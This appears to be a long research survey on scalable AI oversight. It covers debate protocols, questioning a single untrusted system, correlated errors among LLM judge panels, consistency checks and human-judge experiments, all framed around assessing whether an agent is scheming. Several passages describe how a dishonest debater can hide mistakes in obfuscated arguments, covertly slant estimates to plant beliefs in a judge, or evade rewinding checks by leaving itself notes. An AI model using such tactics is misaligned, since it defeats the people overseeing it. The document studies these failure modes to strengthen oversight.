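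Human verdicts vary, so the protocol also has a version in which Alice states probabilities. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and plans to exclude any study with a clear flaw. Alice states how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in a particular study, say 3/4. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to 3/4.

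Small errors in many such probabilities could add up to a wrong conclusion, so the theorem assumes a limit, K, on how fast they can add up. If the probability of every verdict changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than K points. The number of human verdicts needed grows with K², but doesn't otherwise depend on the argument's length. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. The constants behind that number come from a proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer verdicts.

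A more serious limitation is that Alice has to write everything out. For a large change to a program, she would have to document why every piece works in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that an AI system's reasoning may be short, but a version people can check may be far too long to produce. An expert may likewise recognize the right answer quickly using concepts that would take a layperson years to learn. In such cases the debaters can unpack only parts of the argument, and Alice can hide mistakes in the rest.

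### Betting on the claims

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the game so that Bob doesn't have to find the mistake:

1. Alice divides her claim into several smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are to be true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They divide that claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

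Alice scores points if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and more points if the error is larger. Before the last round, when there is no human verdict yet, she scores by spotting inconsistencies between Bob's estimates in consecutive rounds.

Suppose Alice now divides the possible factors of RSA-2048 into ten ranges and claims that each one is empty. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, he will probably be off by only one point, so she gains very little from the trick.

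The paper proves that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from gaining much by being wrong and takes only somewhat more computation than hers. But the bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is about 33,000 for five claims and about 10^18 for twenty, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

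The game also makes it harder for Alice to win when she is right. Suppose her conclusion follows from ten true claims and needs all of them. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He is then off by only 10 percentage points on each claim, but completely wrong about the conclusion. To exclude such arguments, the theorem requires stability, which means that if the probability of each smaller claim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ times ε. In this example ρ is 10. The smaller ρ is, the more an honest Alice is guaranteed to earn.

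If every argument Alice can find for a true claim is unstable, she will tend to lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because instability doesn't help her win with a false claim. That seems right for the safety assessment, where rejecting a harmless agent usually does much less harm than releasing a scheming one. The guarantee has other weaknesses, since it holds only on average over many questions and Bob may need a different strategy for each of Alice's.

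The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

Those three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since found a simpler game that works for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI system that does social science research. Alice, who defends the research, says that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. The judge would accept this if most published papers on the subject were correct and supported the assumption.

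Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, meet this standard. If there is really no majority, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has slightly more than a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. The calculation is the same for a literature of any size. If two thirds of the papers supposedly support the assumption but at most half really do, Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers:

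(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If Bob checks ten of the papers at random, he has about a 94% chance of catching at least one lie, even if he has no idea which papers she misreported.

Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single misreported paper would destroy the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it only one time in 50. Bob has to check all 50 to be sure of catching it. Under the new rules, he can object that the argument is too sensitive to mistakes, and Alice then loses immediately, even if all 50 papers are sound. She therefore has to look for an argument that is less sensitive to mistakes.

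For other kinds of argument, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight so that any set of mistakes that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest total weight that all the claims together can have under this rule is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which is the ρ in the stability condition. If mistakes have changed the conclusion and Bob picks a claim at random in proportion to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a mistaken one. In the example with 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. With 50 papers, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

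Deciding whether a paper is correct may take further argument, so the debate can have several levels. With d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a false conclusion, and the number of debates needed to catch it reliably grows in proportion to ρ^d. Suppose ρ is 4 and there are three levels, with 99 smaller claims under each claim. People would have to answer 970,299 questions in the full procedure. In one debate they answer a single question, and Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. Running the debate 191 times raises that chance to at least 95%.

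In this game, honesty is guaranteed to be each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. An honest Alice still has to be able to answer the smaller questions correctly, while Bob only has to understand how the claims support the conclusion.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do much better. If a checker asks m questions, some set of verdicts would reverse the conclusion if changed, but the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about any of them. Unless m is large, the checker will usually give the same answer whether or not those verdicts are changed. To be right at least 95% of the time in both cases, it has to ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 58 in the example with three levels. This is true even if Bob is honest and the checker can see every claim in the argument.

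If a single bad clause or conflicting pair makes the contract unsound, the conclusion is as sensitive as it can be, so ρ^d is 12,502,500 and random checks don't reduce the work. But the bound counts the verdicts that Bob predicts as well as those that people give. An AI system could probably make 12.5 million predictions without much trouble, and then show the judge the one bad clause. Doubly-efficient debate therefore looks like the better method for contracts.

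The safety assessment relies on many weak pieces of evidence, and ρ can be small in such cases. Random checks can work even if one hidden flaw has distorted many of the results, as long as people recognize the flaw when they see it. But the debaters have to agree in advance on how the smaller claims determine the conclusion. "Go with the majority of papers" is one such rule, but there is no agreed rule for the evidence about scheming.

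### Questioning a single AI system

*How to Avoid Debate* objects that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of which is truthful. This may be a lot to ask when people are unsure whether they can trust any system. The alternative is for a person to question a single system that may be lying.

For ordinary computations, mathematicians have known since the early 1990s that a fast checker can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning one powerful but untrusted system. The proof turns the computation into polynomials, so that a mistake in one place shows up at almost every point the checker might test. This requires the program behind every step of the computation, and nobody has such a program for human judgment.

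A theorem about overseeing AI therefore has to work when human judgment is a black box. Complexity theorists say that a result relativizes if it holds for any black box. The single-system result for PSPACE does not relativize, and neither does the PCP theorem about formal proofs. The 2018 debate theorem relativizes because the debaters narrow their dispute to one verdict, which the judge can ask for. Developers could apply the older methods to a reward model, since they have its code, but they would then be verifying what the reward model would output, not what people would say.

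No method that uses a single system can efficiently check every computation that relies on a black box. If the final answer depends on each of a million unpredictable verdicts, the checker has to check them all. *How to Avoid Debate* gives methods for two special cases.

In one case, the computation is robust, meaning that its answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the verdicts, say 1%, change. The AI system supplies the verdicts along with its answer. If the answer is wrong, either it doesn't follow from those verdicts, which standard mathematical methods can detect, or more than 1% of the verdicts are wrong. If more than 1% are wrong, checking 299 at random will find at least one wrong verdict more than 95% of the time.

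The checker can't read the whole list of verdicts, so the AI system might make up each entry when asked for it, and tailor it to the earlier questions. *How to Avoid Debate* has the system send a kind of checksum of the list at the start, which limits its freedom to change the entries later. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, the checker controls the computer that runs the AI system, and can save the system's state, ask for one entry, restore the state and ask for another. The system can't tailor its answer to questions it no longer remembers, unless it has left itself notes elsewhere. In an experiment with computations that used up to 67 million verdicts, the checker typically needed about 76. However, the verdicts came from a small image classifier, and the method saved the checker time only for computations with more than about seven million verdicts.

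In the other special case, the black box's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Changing one answer would then force changes to almost all the others, so the checker needs only one verdict. Programmers can put a database into this form, but as far as anyone knows, human judgment doesn't have this structure.

Robustness is closely related to the condition that Li and colleagues use, so questioning one system still requires arguments that can survive mistakes. The two approaches may also be similar in practice, because Bob's job in the newest game is mostly to pick claims at random, and a short program could do that in simple cases such as the 99 papers.

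### Learning how to win

Even if a theorem shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, training may not find it. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from the judge's verdicts.

In one of their examples, the debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round. A proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments, and a responder replies. One argument is conclusive, so the judge gives the correct answer whatever the responder says. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge agrees with the responder. The proposer sticks with any combination of answer and argument that wins, and otherwise tries a new one.

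The proposer has a 1/4 chance of starting with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument. If the responder simply agrees, the judge rules for the proposer, and the debaters repeat the mistake forever. The usual training objective for a responder is to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case. This doesn't discourage agreeing, because in the worst case the proposer always has a conclusive argument and every responder loses every round, so all responders score the same. Lechner and colleagues suggest scoring the responder only on debates it could have won. The responder then does best by always disagreeing, and the proposer finds the right combination after an average of 1.5 losses.

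They also construct a case where opponents scored in this way can still be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's standards make at most one mistake. In some cases, a few misjudged debates can also lead to many more wrong answers. These are tiny artificial problems, and real language models start out knowing a good deal about how people judge arguments. But the examples are a good reason not to assume that training will find a winning strategy just because one exists.

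### What else the judge comes to believe

Even if training works and the judge reaches the correct verdict, the judge may pick up other beliefs from the debate. In an example from *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the debaters argue about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater could prove it in many ways, and can choose evidence that suggests the owners neglected the bridge's maintenance. The judge was never asked about maintenance and may not notice having formed an opinion about it. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge could reach the correct verdict and still blame the wrong people.

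The paper studies this possibility in the probability version of doubly-efficient debate. The rules have to allow small errors in Alice's probabilities, because even an honest debater can only estimate them. This tolerance lets her shift each of her estimates slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to convey. Each shift is too small for Bob to win an objection, but together the shifts convey more information as the number of rounds grows.

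With K = 1, shifts of less than 1/2,400 are safe for Alice. The information she conveys grows with the square of the shift, so she would probably need millions of rounds to convey much this way. The channel therefore looks fairly harmless in the mathematical model. Debaters who argue in ordinary language have far more freedom, since they can choose which facts to mention, in what order and with what emphasis.

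The paper's partial remedy is to let Bob also object to the average of Alice's errors over many recent rounds. A steady slant shows up in this average because honest errors tend to cancel out. A window of 256 rounds is enough to catch a steady shift of 1/2,400. Longer windows catch smaller shifts but give the judge more to check. Alice could still avoid detection with a slant that keeps changing direction or one that depends on which true facts she leaves out.

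## Whether agreement among checkers is evidence of truth

Asking several checkers the same question and seeing whether they agree is much simpler than running a debate, which needs rules, rounds and a trained opponent. Developers already do this when they have several AI models grade another model's answers and keep only the verdicts that most of them share. They treat agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. They can do this without accepting the view of Kripke's Wittgenstein that talk of correctness rests on agreement. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on whether the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

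### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed how a group of mediocre judges can nearly always be right. Suppose 15 judges each decide whether a clause is void. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. The majority is right if at least eight judges are, and the chance of that is

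Σ (k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15 − k) ≈ 0.95

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 15. Three such judges would produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and 101 would produce a wrong one less than once in 10,000 cases. In general, if there are two options and independent judges who are each right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The theorem also works in reverse. If each judge is right only 30% of the time, a majority of 15 is wrong 95% of the time.

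Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the assumptions of independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Judges often share a source of error, such as a misleading precedent they have all read. If we consider only the cases where that precedent applies, the judges' remaining differences may well be independent. But in those cases each judge is probably wrong more often than right, so adding judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

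### What a panel with shared errors is worth

The correlation of two judges' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always go wrong together. If every pair in a panel of n judges has the same correlation, the effective number of independent judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When the correlation between judges is r = 0.5, 15 judges provide about as much evidence as two independent judges (15/8). Adding more hardly helps, because even a million would provide no more evidence than two independent judges.

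The formula measures how much the share of mistaken judges varies from question to question. In a large panel of independent judges who are each right 70% of the time, about 30% are wrong on any question. If the judges' errors are instead perfectly correlated, either all of them are wrong or none are. With 15 judges and a correlation of 0.5, the share varies about as much as it would with two independent judges. The 15 votes on one question therefore give much less information about the judges' error rate than 15 independent votes would.

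But the formula doesn't give the chance that the majority is right. Suppose 15 judges all copy the same source on half the questions and judge independently on the rest. If the source and the judges are each right 70% of the time, r is 0.5 and the majority is right 82.5% of the time. On a second panel of 15, every judge gets the easiest 54% of the questions right, but the rest are misleading, and each judge independently has only a 35% chance of getting them right. The judges are still right 70% of the time on average and r is still 0.5, but the majority is right only about 59% of the time, which is less often than one judge picked at random.

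### Panels of AI models

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, whereas two models guessing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

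Majority voting had some benefit, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not help. The average model scored about 75%, and the majority beat 11 of the 15, so a lawyer who didn't know which model was best would have gained by asking them all and taking the majority answer. But if the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

Flawed questions probably caused some of the shared errors. Two of the ten hardest questions depended on a document that the models never received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

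*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on a much larger scale. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Among 349 models tested on another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with the 13% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

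When one model grades another and both make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They also found that graders underrated stronger models, because a grader cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

Two models can agree often simply because both are accurate. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how far agreement exceeds what the models' accuracy would produce by chance. The researchers had nine models grade answers without an answer key, and every grader favored models that resembled it, even after controlling for accuracy.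 One Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same material. In the study, more capable models also made more similar mistakes.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) assembled a panel of ten judges by giving five small models two different prompts each, and asked them which of two responses was better. On 1,133 comparisons, the average correlation of their errors was 0.21, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.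 On 300 comparisons from a safety dataset, the three were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Hossain and colleagues also show that counting votes can mislead. In up to 28% of their test panels, a statistical test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference between two systems, but a test that treated each comparison as one observation did not.

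A panel's majority can be unreliable even when the correlation between its judges' votes is low. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues altered the reference answers for up to a fifth of 2,000 comparisons, so that a biased subgroup of judges led the panel to the wrong verdict. The majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

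### When consensus works

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) got much better results from consensus. One model wrote 12 candidate answers to each problem. A panel of models from different companies then solved the problem separately, without seeing the candidates, and Liu selected the answer that most of the panel reached. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this gave the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the most common of the 12 candidates. No way of choosing among the candidates could have done better, because all 12 were wrong on the other problems.

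Liu also compared the panel with four verifiers, models that other researchers had trained to score solutions. The panel clearly beat three of them on both a set of 500 mathematics problems and a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. It also scored slightly higher than the best verifier on both sets, but those differences could be due to chance.

When the whole panel agreed, it was almost always right in mathematics, but not elsewhere:

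| Questions | Share on which all four models gave the same wrong answer | Accuracy when all four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 competition mathematics | 0% | 100% |
| 500 mathematics problems | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| Broad knowledge, up to ten options | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The models in Liu's panel were not especially independent and often failed on the same problems. The errors of models from different families had a correlation of 0.47, about the same as the 0.42 that Hossain and colleagues found between leading models from different companies. But in mathematics the models gave different wrong answers, which split the vote. A right answer can win with two votes out of four if the two wrong ones differ. When judges choose between two responses, the wrong votes can't split this way because every judge who is wrong picks the same response.

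Liu's model of this has a term for how popular the most popular wrong answer is. Suppose four models all fail on 10% of questions. If each failing model has a 90% chance of giving the popular wrong answer, they are unanimously wrong on

0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.6%

of all questions. If that chance is only 20%, they are unanimously wrong about once in 6,000 questions. Having more options doesn't necessarily help, as the last row of the table shows, because one of them may still attract most of the mistakes. On the science questions, the unanimous errors came from shared habits, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

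The results also differ because the researchers made different comparisons. Manrique and colleagues compared the majority with the best of 15 models, the worst of which scored 57.7%. Liu used a panel of strong models and compared its vote mainly with other ways of choosing an answer. Liu accepts that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the panel's members are very unequal, but points out that people seldom know in advance which member that is.

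Agreement should therefore be most useful when checkers work out long answers separately, there are many ways to go wrong, and no particular mistake is tempting. The trillion-digit sum is an ideal case because two machines are very unlikely to print the same wrong total unless they share a fault. Questions such as "Does this clause protect the client?" and "Is this agent safe to release?" usually get a yes or a no, so checkers who make different mistakes can still arrive at the same wrong answer. Checkers who had to give their reasons would provide better evidence, since those who say yes for incompatible reasons don't really support one another.

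### Averaging estimates

For a probability such as the 3% chance of scheming, people would probably average the checkers' estimates instead of taking a vote. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, studied averages of Fermi estimates, which are rough answers to questions such as how many piano tuners work in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 fairly small models. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically reduced the error by only 1.7%. Answers that were independent and unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74–79%.

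A model's answers to any one question varied independently, but around the wrong number. Thirty answers from one model were about as informative as 1.1 answers with independent errors. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, which explained only about a sixth of the error they shared. When the models saw one another's answers and revised their own over three rounds, the spread fell by 93%, but the shared error barely changed. Someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake this agreement for accuracy.

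A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6% less error than teams built from a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Larger models may have smaller shared errors, but averaging couldn't remove those either.

Working out how much weight each model deserves can give better results. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models to estimate the probabilities of events that people had bet on. A program that learned how to weight the models from 160 past questions did better on 94 newer questions than any single model or simple average. Kallem (2026), in *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, trained a program to choose among the answers of three small models, and it was right 8.1 percentage points more often than their majority. But both programs learned from questions whose correct answers were already known. Kallem used about 3,200 such questions, and nobody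 has a comparable set of correct safety assessments.

### Checking a model against itself

A person who can't judge any of a model's answers may still notice that two of them can't both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts Argentina has a 50% chance of winning the World Cup. The model should then give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team has to do that to win the tournament. If it predicts 40%, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

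Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns and no castling available doesn't change who is winning, but on 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In one game position, Leela estimated a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after its own recommended move, and even a novice could see that something had gone wrong. Giving the program eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

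They also asked GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions, and it was sometimes more likely to grant bail when the suspect had committed more crimes. People may disagree about who should get bail, but hardly anyone would defend that pattern.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how inconsistent a set of predictions is by the profit a bettor could guarantee from betting against them. In a simplified example, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on each outcome. Each ticket pays $1 if its outcome happens. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

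Passing such tests is much weaker evidence of truth than failing them is of error. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, because true answers can't contradict one another, but false answers can be consistent too. A chess program that rated every position as a draw would pass all of the checks that Fluri and colleagues used. A forecaster who gave a 1% chance of rain and a 99% chance of dry weather every day would offer bettors no guaranteed profit, even in the rainy season.

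Consistency is still some evidence of truth if the questions are varied and a wrong answer to one would be hard to fit with the others. A witness whose account stays consistent across fifty small details is more believable than one who only repeats the main claim. However, *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that nobody knows whether consistency across a fixed number of questions is enough to ensure consistency overall. An AI system might give compatible answers to every question its assessors asked and still contradict itself on another.

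### Training on consistency and on majority answers

Developers can also train a model to be consistent, which is attractive when nobody can supply correct answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a method that searches for labels the model can predict from one another, and subtracts points for contradictions. Without that penalty, labeling everything "true" could get a high score. Training on the labels the method found worked as well as training on correct ones for checking school mathematics and common misconceptions. The same was true for guessing which blog post a man had written, where accuracy was about 80%.

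*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a preference for answers that are simple to describe given what the model has already learned. On this account, favoring coherent answers works because a model trained on a vast amount of text has already learned a good deal about what is true, and the method helps bring out that knowledge. A model that had learned mostly falsehoods could be just as coherent. Canavan and colleagues add that the usual tests were favorable in other ways, because they had similar numbers of true and false statements and the model could give a definite answer to every question. By contrast, a collection of AI agents may include very few schemers, and some questions about them may have no definite answer.

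A cruder method is to sample many answers from a model, treat the most common one as correct, and reward the model for giving it. *Co-RL* (2026) analyzes a question with one right and one wrong answer. If p is the chance that the model gives the right one, training changes it at the rate

dp/dt = η p(1 − p) G(p)

where η sets the speed of learning, and G(p) is positive if p is above one half and negative if it is below. A model that starts out right 51% of the time therefore moves toward always being right, and one that starts at 49% moves toward always being wrong. With more than two possible answers, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training makes the model settle on whichever answer it already favored. The votes become unanimous either way, so unanimity after training reveals very little.

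Actual training can go better than this, because a model trains on many questions at once. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) followed a model through 20 steps of majority training. At the start, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard mathematics problems. By the end, the majority was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as random variation would explain. Perhaps what the model learned from problems where its majority was right helped it on the others. If so, the method depends on the model being right often enough at the start.

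*Co-RL* proposes having models learn from one another's majority answers instead of their own. A model that is usually wrong about a question can then learn the right answer from one that is usually right. But if both favor the same wrong answer, each reinforces the other's mistake.

### Why agreement needs an answer key

All the studies that report how often agreement is right compare it with a separate answer key. Manrique and colleagues used answers approved by legal experts, and Douven used the outcomes of the events. Researchers need a key to calculate how strongly errors are correlated, because otherwise they wouldn't know which answers were wrong. Fluri and colleagues could prove without a key that some answers were wrong, but they assumed that each question had a true answer, and they couldn't count the mistakes that passed their checks.

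This is a problem for defining the correct answer as the one most checkers give. By that definition, the majority vote of the 15 models scored 100% on Colombian law, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong whenever the others outvoted it. Condorcet's theorem doesn't support the definition either. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. If the majority's vote made an answer correct, the majority would always be right, however poor the judges were, and the theorem would be trivial.

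The key can itself record human judgment. For one of the tests in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, it was the majority vote of four people on which response was more helpful and harmless. Someone who thinks that assisted human judgment defines correctness can therefore accept these findings, provided that the judgment in the key is separate from the votes it is used to grade. The experts who wrote the Colombian key could also have made mistakes, and when all 15 models disagree with it, there is good reason to reread the question.

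A safety assessment may have no answer key. If ten AI checkers agree that a new agent is harmless, their agreement may be as much evidence as ten independent opinions or barely more than one, and no one can tell which from the votes alone.

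## Whether judges pick the right side when they cannot check the answer

The theorems about debate take people's verdicts as given, so only experiments can show whether those verdicts are correct. Researchers choose questions with known answers, keep the judge from looking up the answers, and count how often the judge picks the right side.

### A judge who has not read the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories the judges had never read. Two debaters who could read the story argued, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. They could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Twelve of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team.

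The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant who argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore be right half the time. Consultancy represents the worst case of training on human feedback, where a rater gets information only from the system being rated and cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one.

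Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The debates were about a third shorter and, on average, showed the judge only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no detectable advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

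Questions about a hidden story suit debate unusually well, because a debater can often settle a point by quoting the story. In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between strong AI models also helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the text, but that stronger consultants made judges less accurate. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on questions where the debaters had no hidden text, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when answering alone.

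### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges in the story experiment had no opinion before the debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analyzed 507 people's answers to questions about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of at most 100 words each.

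Each person first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements, said how sure they were, read the debate and chose again. The researchers kept the groups roughly balanced between people who began with the true general belief and those who began with the false one.

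| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate; majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate; majority of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people in the first row, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 switched to the wrong one. Their average confidence also rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Since the consultants argued for the false statement half the time, these results are roughly what would happen if most people believed whatever their consultant told them.

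The improvement from debate was modest. The judges started below 50%, and coin flips on 92 questions would get at least 57.6% right about one time in eleven. Random switching would also pull a low score up toward 50%, but it can't explain the whole change, because about 35% of the people with a wrong answer changed it, compared with 11% of those with a right one. Those who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so they were still wrong more often than right.

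Carro and colleagues produced the voting results by sorting individual answers into 72 sets of three people who had read the same debate but never met, then counting the votes. Weighting votes by confidence makes some sense, because people who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. But consultancy raised confidence more than debate did without improving accuracy, so weighting could do harm where one side controls the evidence. And when most members of a set had started with the false general belief, even the weighted vote was right only 44% of the time. In a separate experiment, people who discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

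The answer key is also open to some doubt, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no specialist checked them. One supposedly true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained "the existing market". The ban came in 1973, but Concorde didn't begin commercial flights until 1976. The supposedly false alternative was that the government had funded research into supersonic passenger flight and then changed its priorities. The government did pay for the development of a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971, so a judge could reasonably have chosen the statement marked false.

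### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. These changes show how much debate added to each judge's own knowledge, not which judge is best. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people were.

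To study AI judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers told models to hold one of the two general beliefs. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with the false belief did slightly worse after the debate, falling from 13% to 8%, while copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same belief improved from 4% to 20%. A model told to hold a belief may not resemble a person who holds it. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the results may reflect how each model balanced two conflicting instructions.

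The researchers then had panels of AI judges discuss the debates. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 26% of the time and a mistaken one 18% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 17% and 9%. In panels of different models, mistaken minorities gave way more often than correct ones. Forcing three copies of Claude to agree lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

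This is weak evidence against the hope that true positions are naturally easier to defend. When one analysis of the three-copy panels accounted for the judges' confidence, the difference between correct and mistaken minorities could easily have been due to chance. The mixed panels also differed in the personas the researchers gave the judges, so the improvement may not have come from using different models.

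### When people already know what the AI thinks

A judge in a debate experiment usually doesn't know which answer the AI system itself favors, but people who oversee a real system often will know or guess it. For example, someone assessing whether an agent is scheming probably knows that the agent denies it.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people in this position. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of research suggestions written by GPT-4.

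People with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so someone who accepted every answer without doing any research would have done at least as well. On average, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong.

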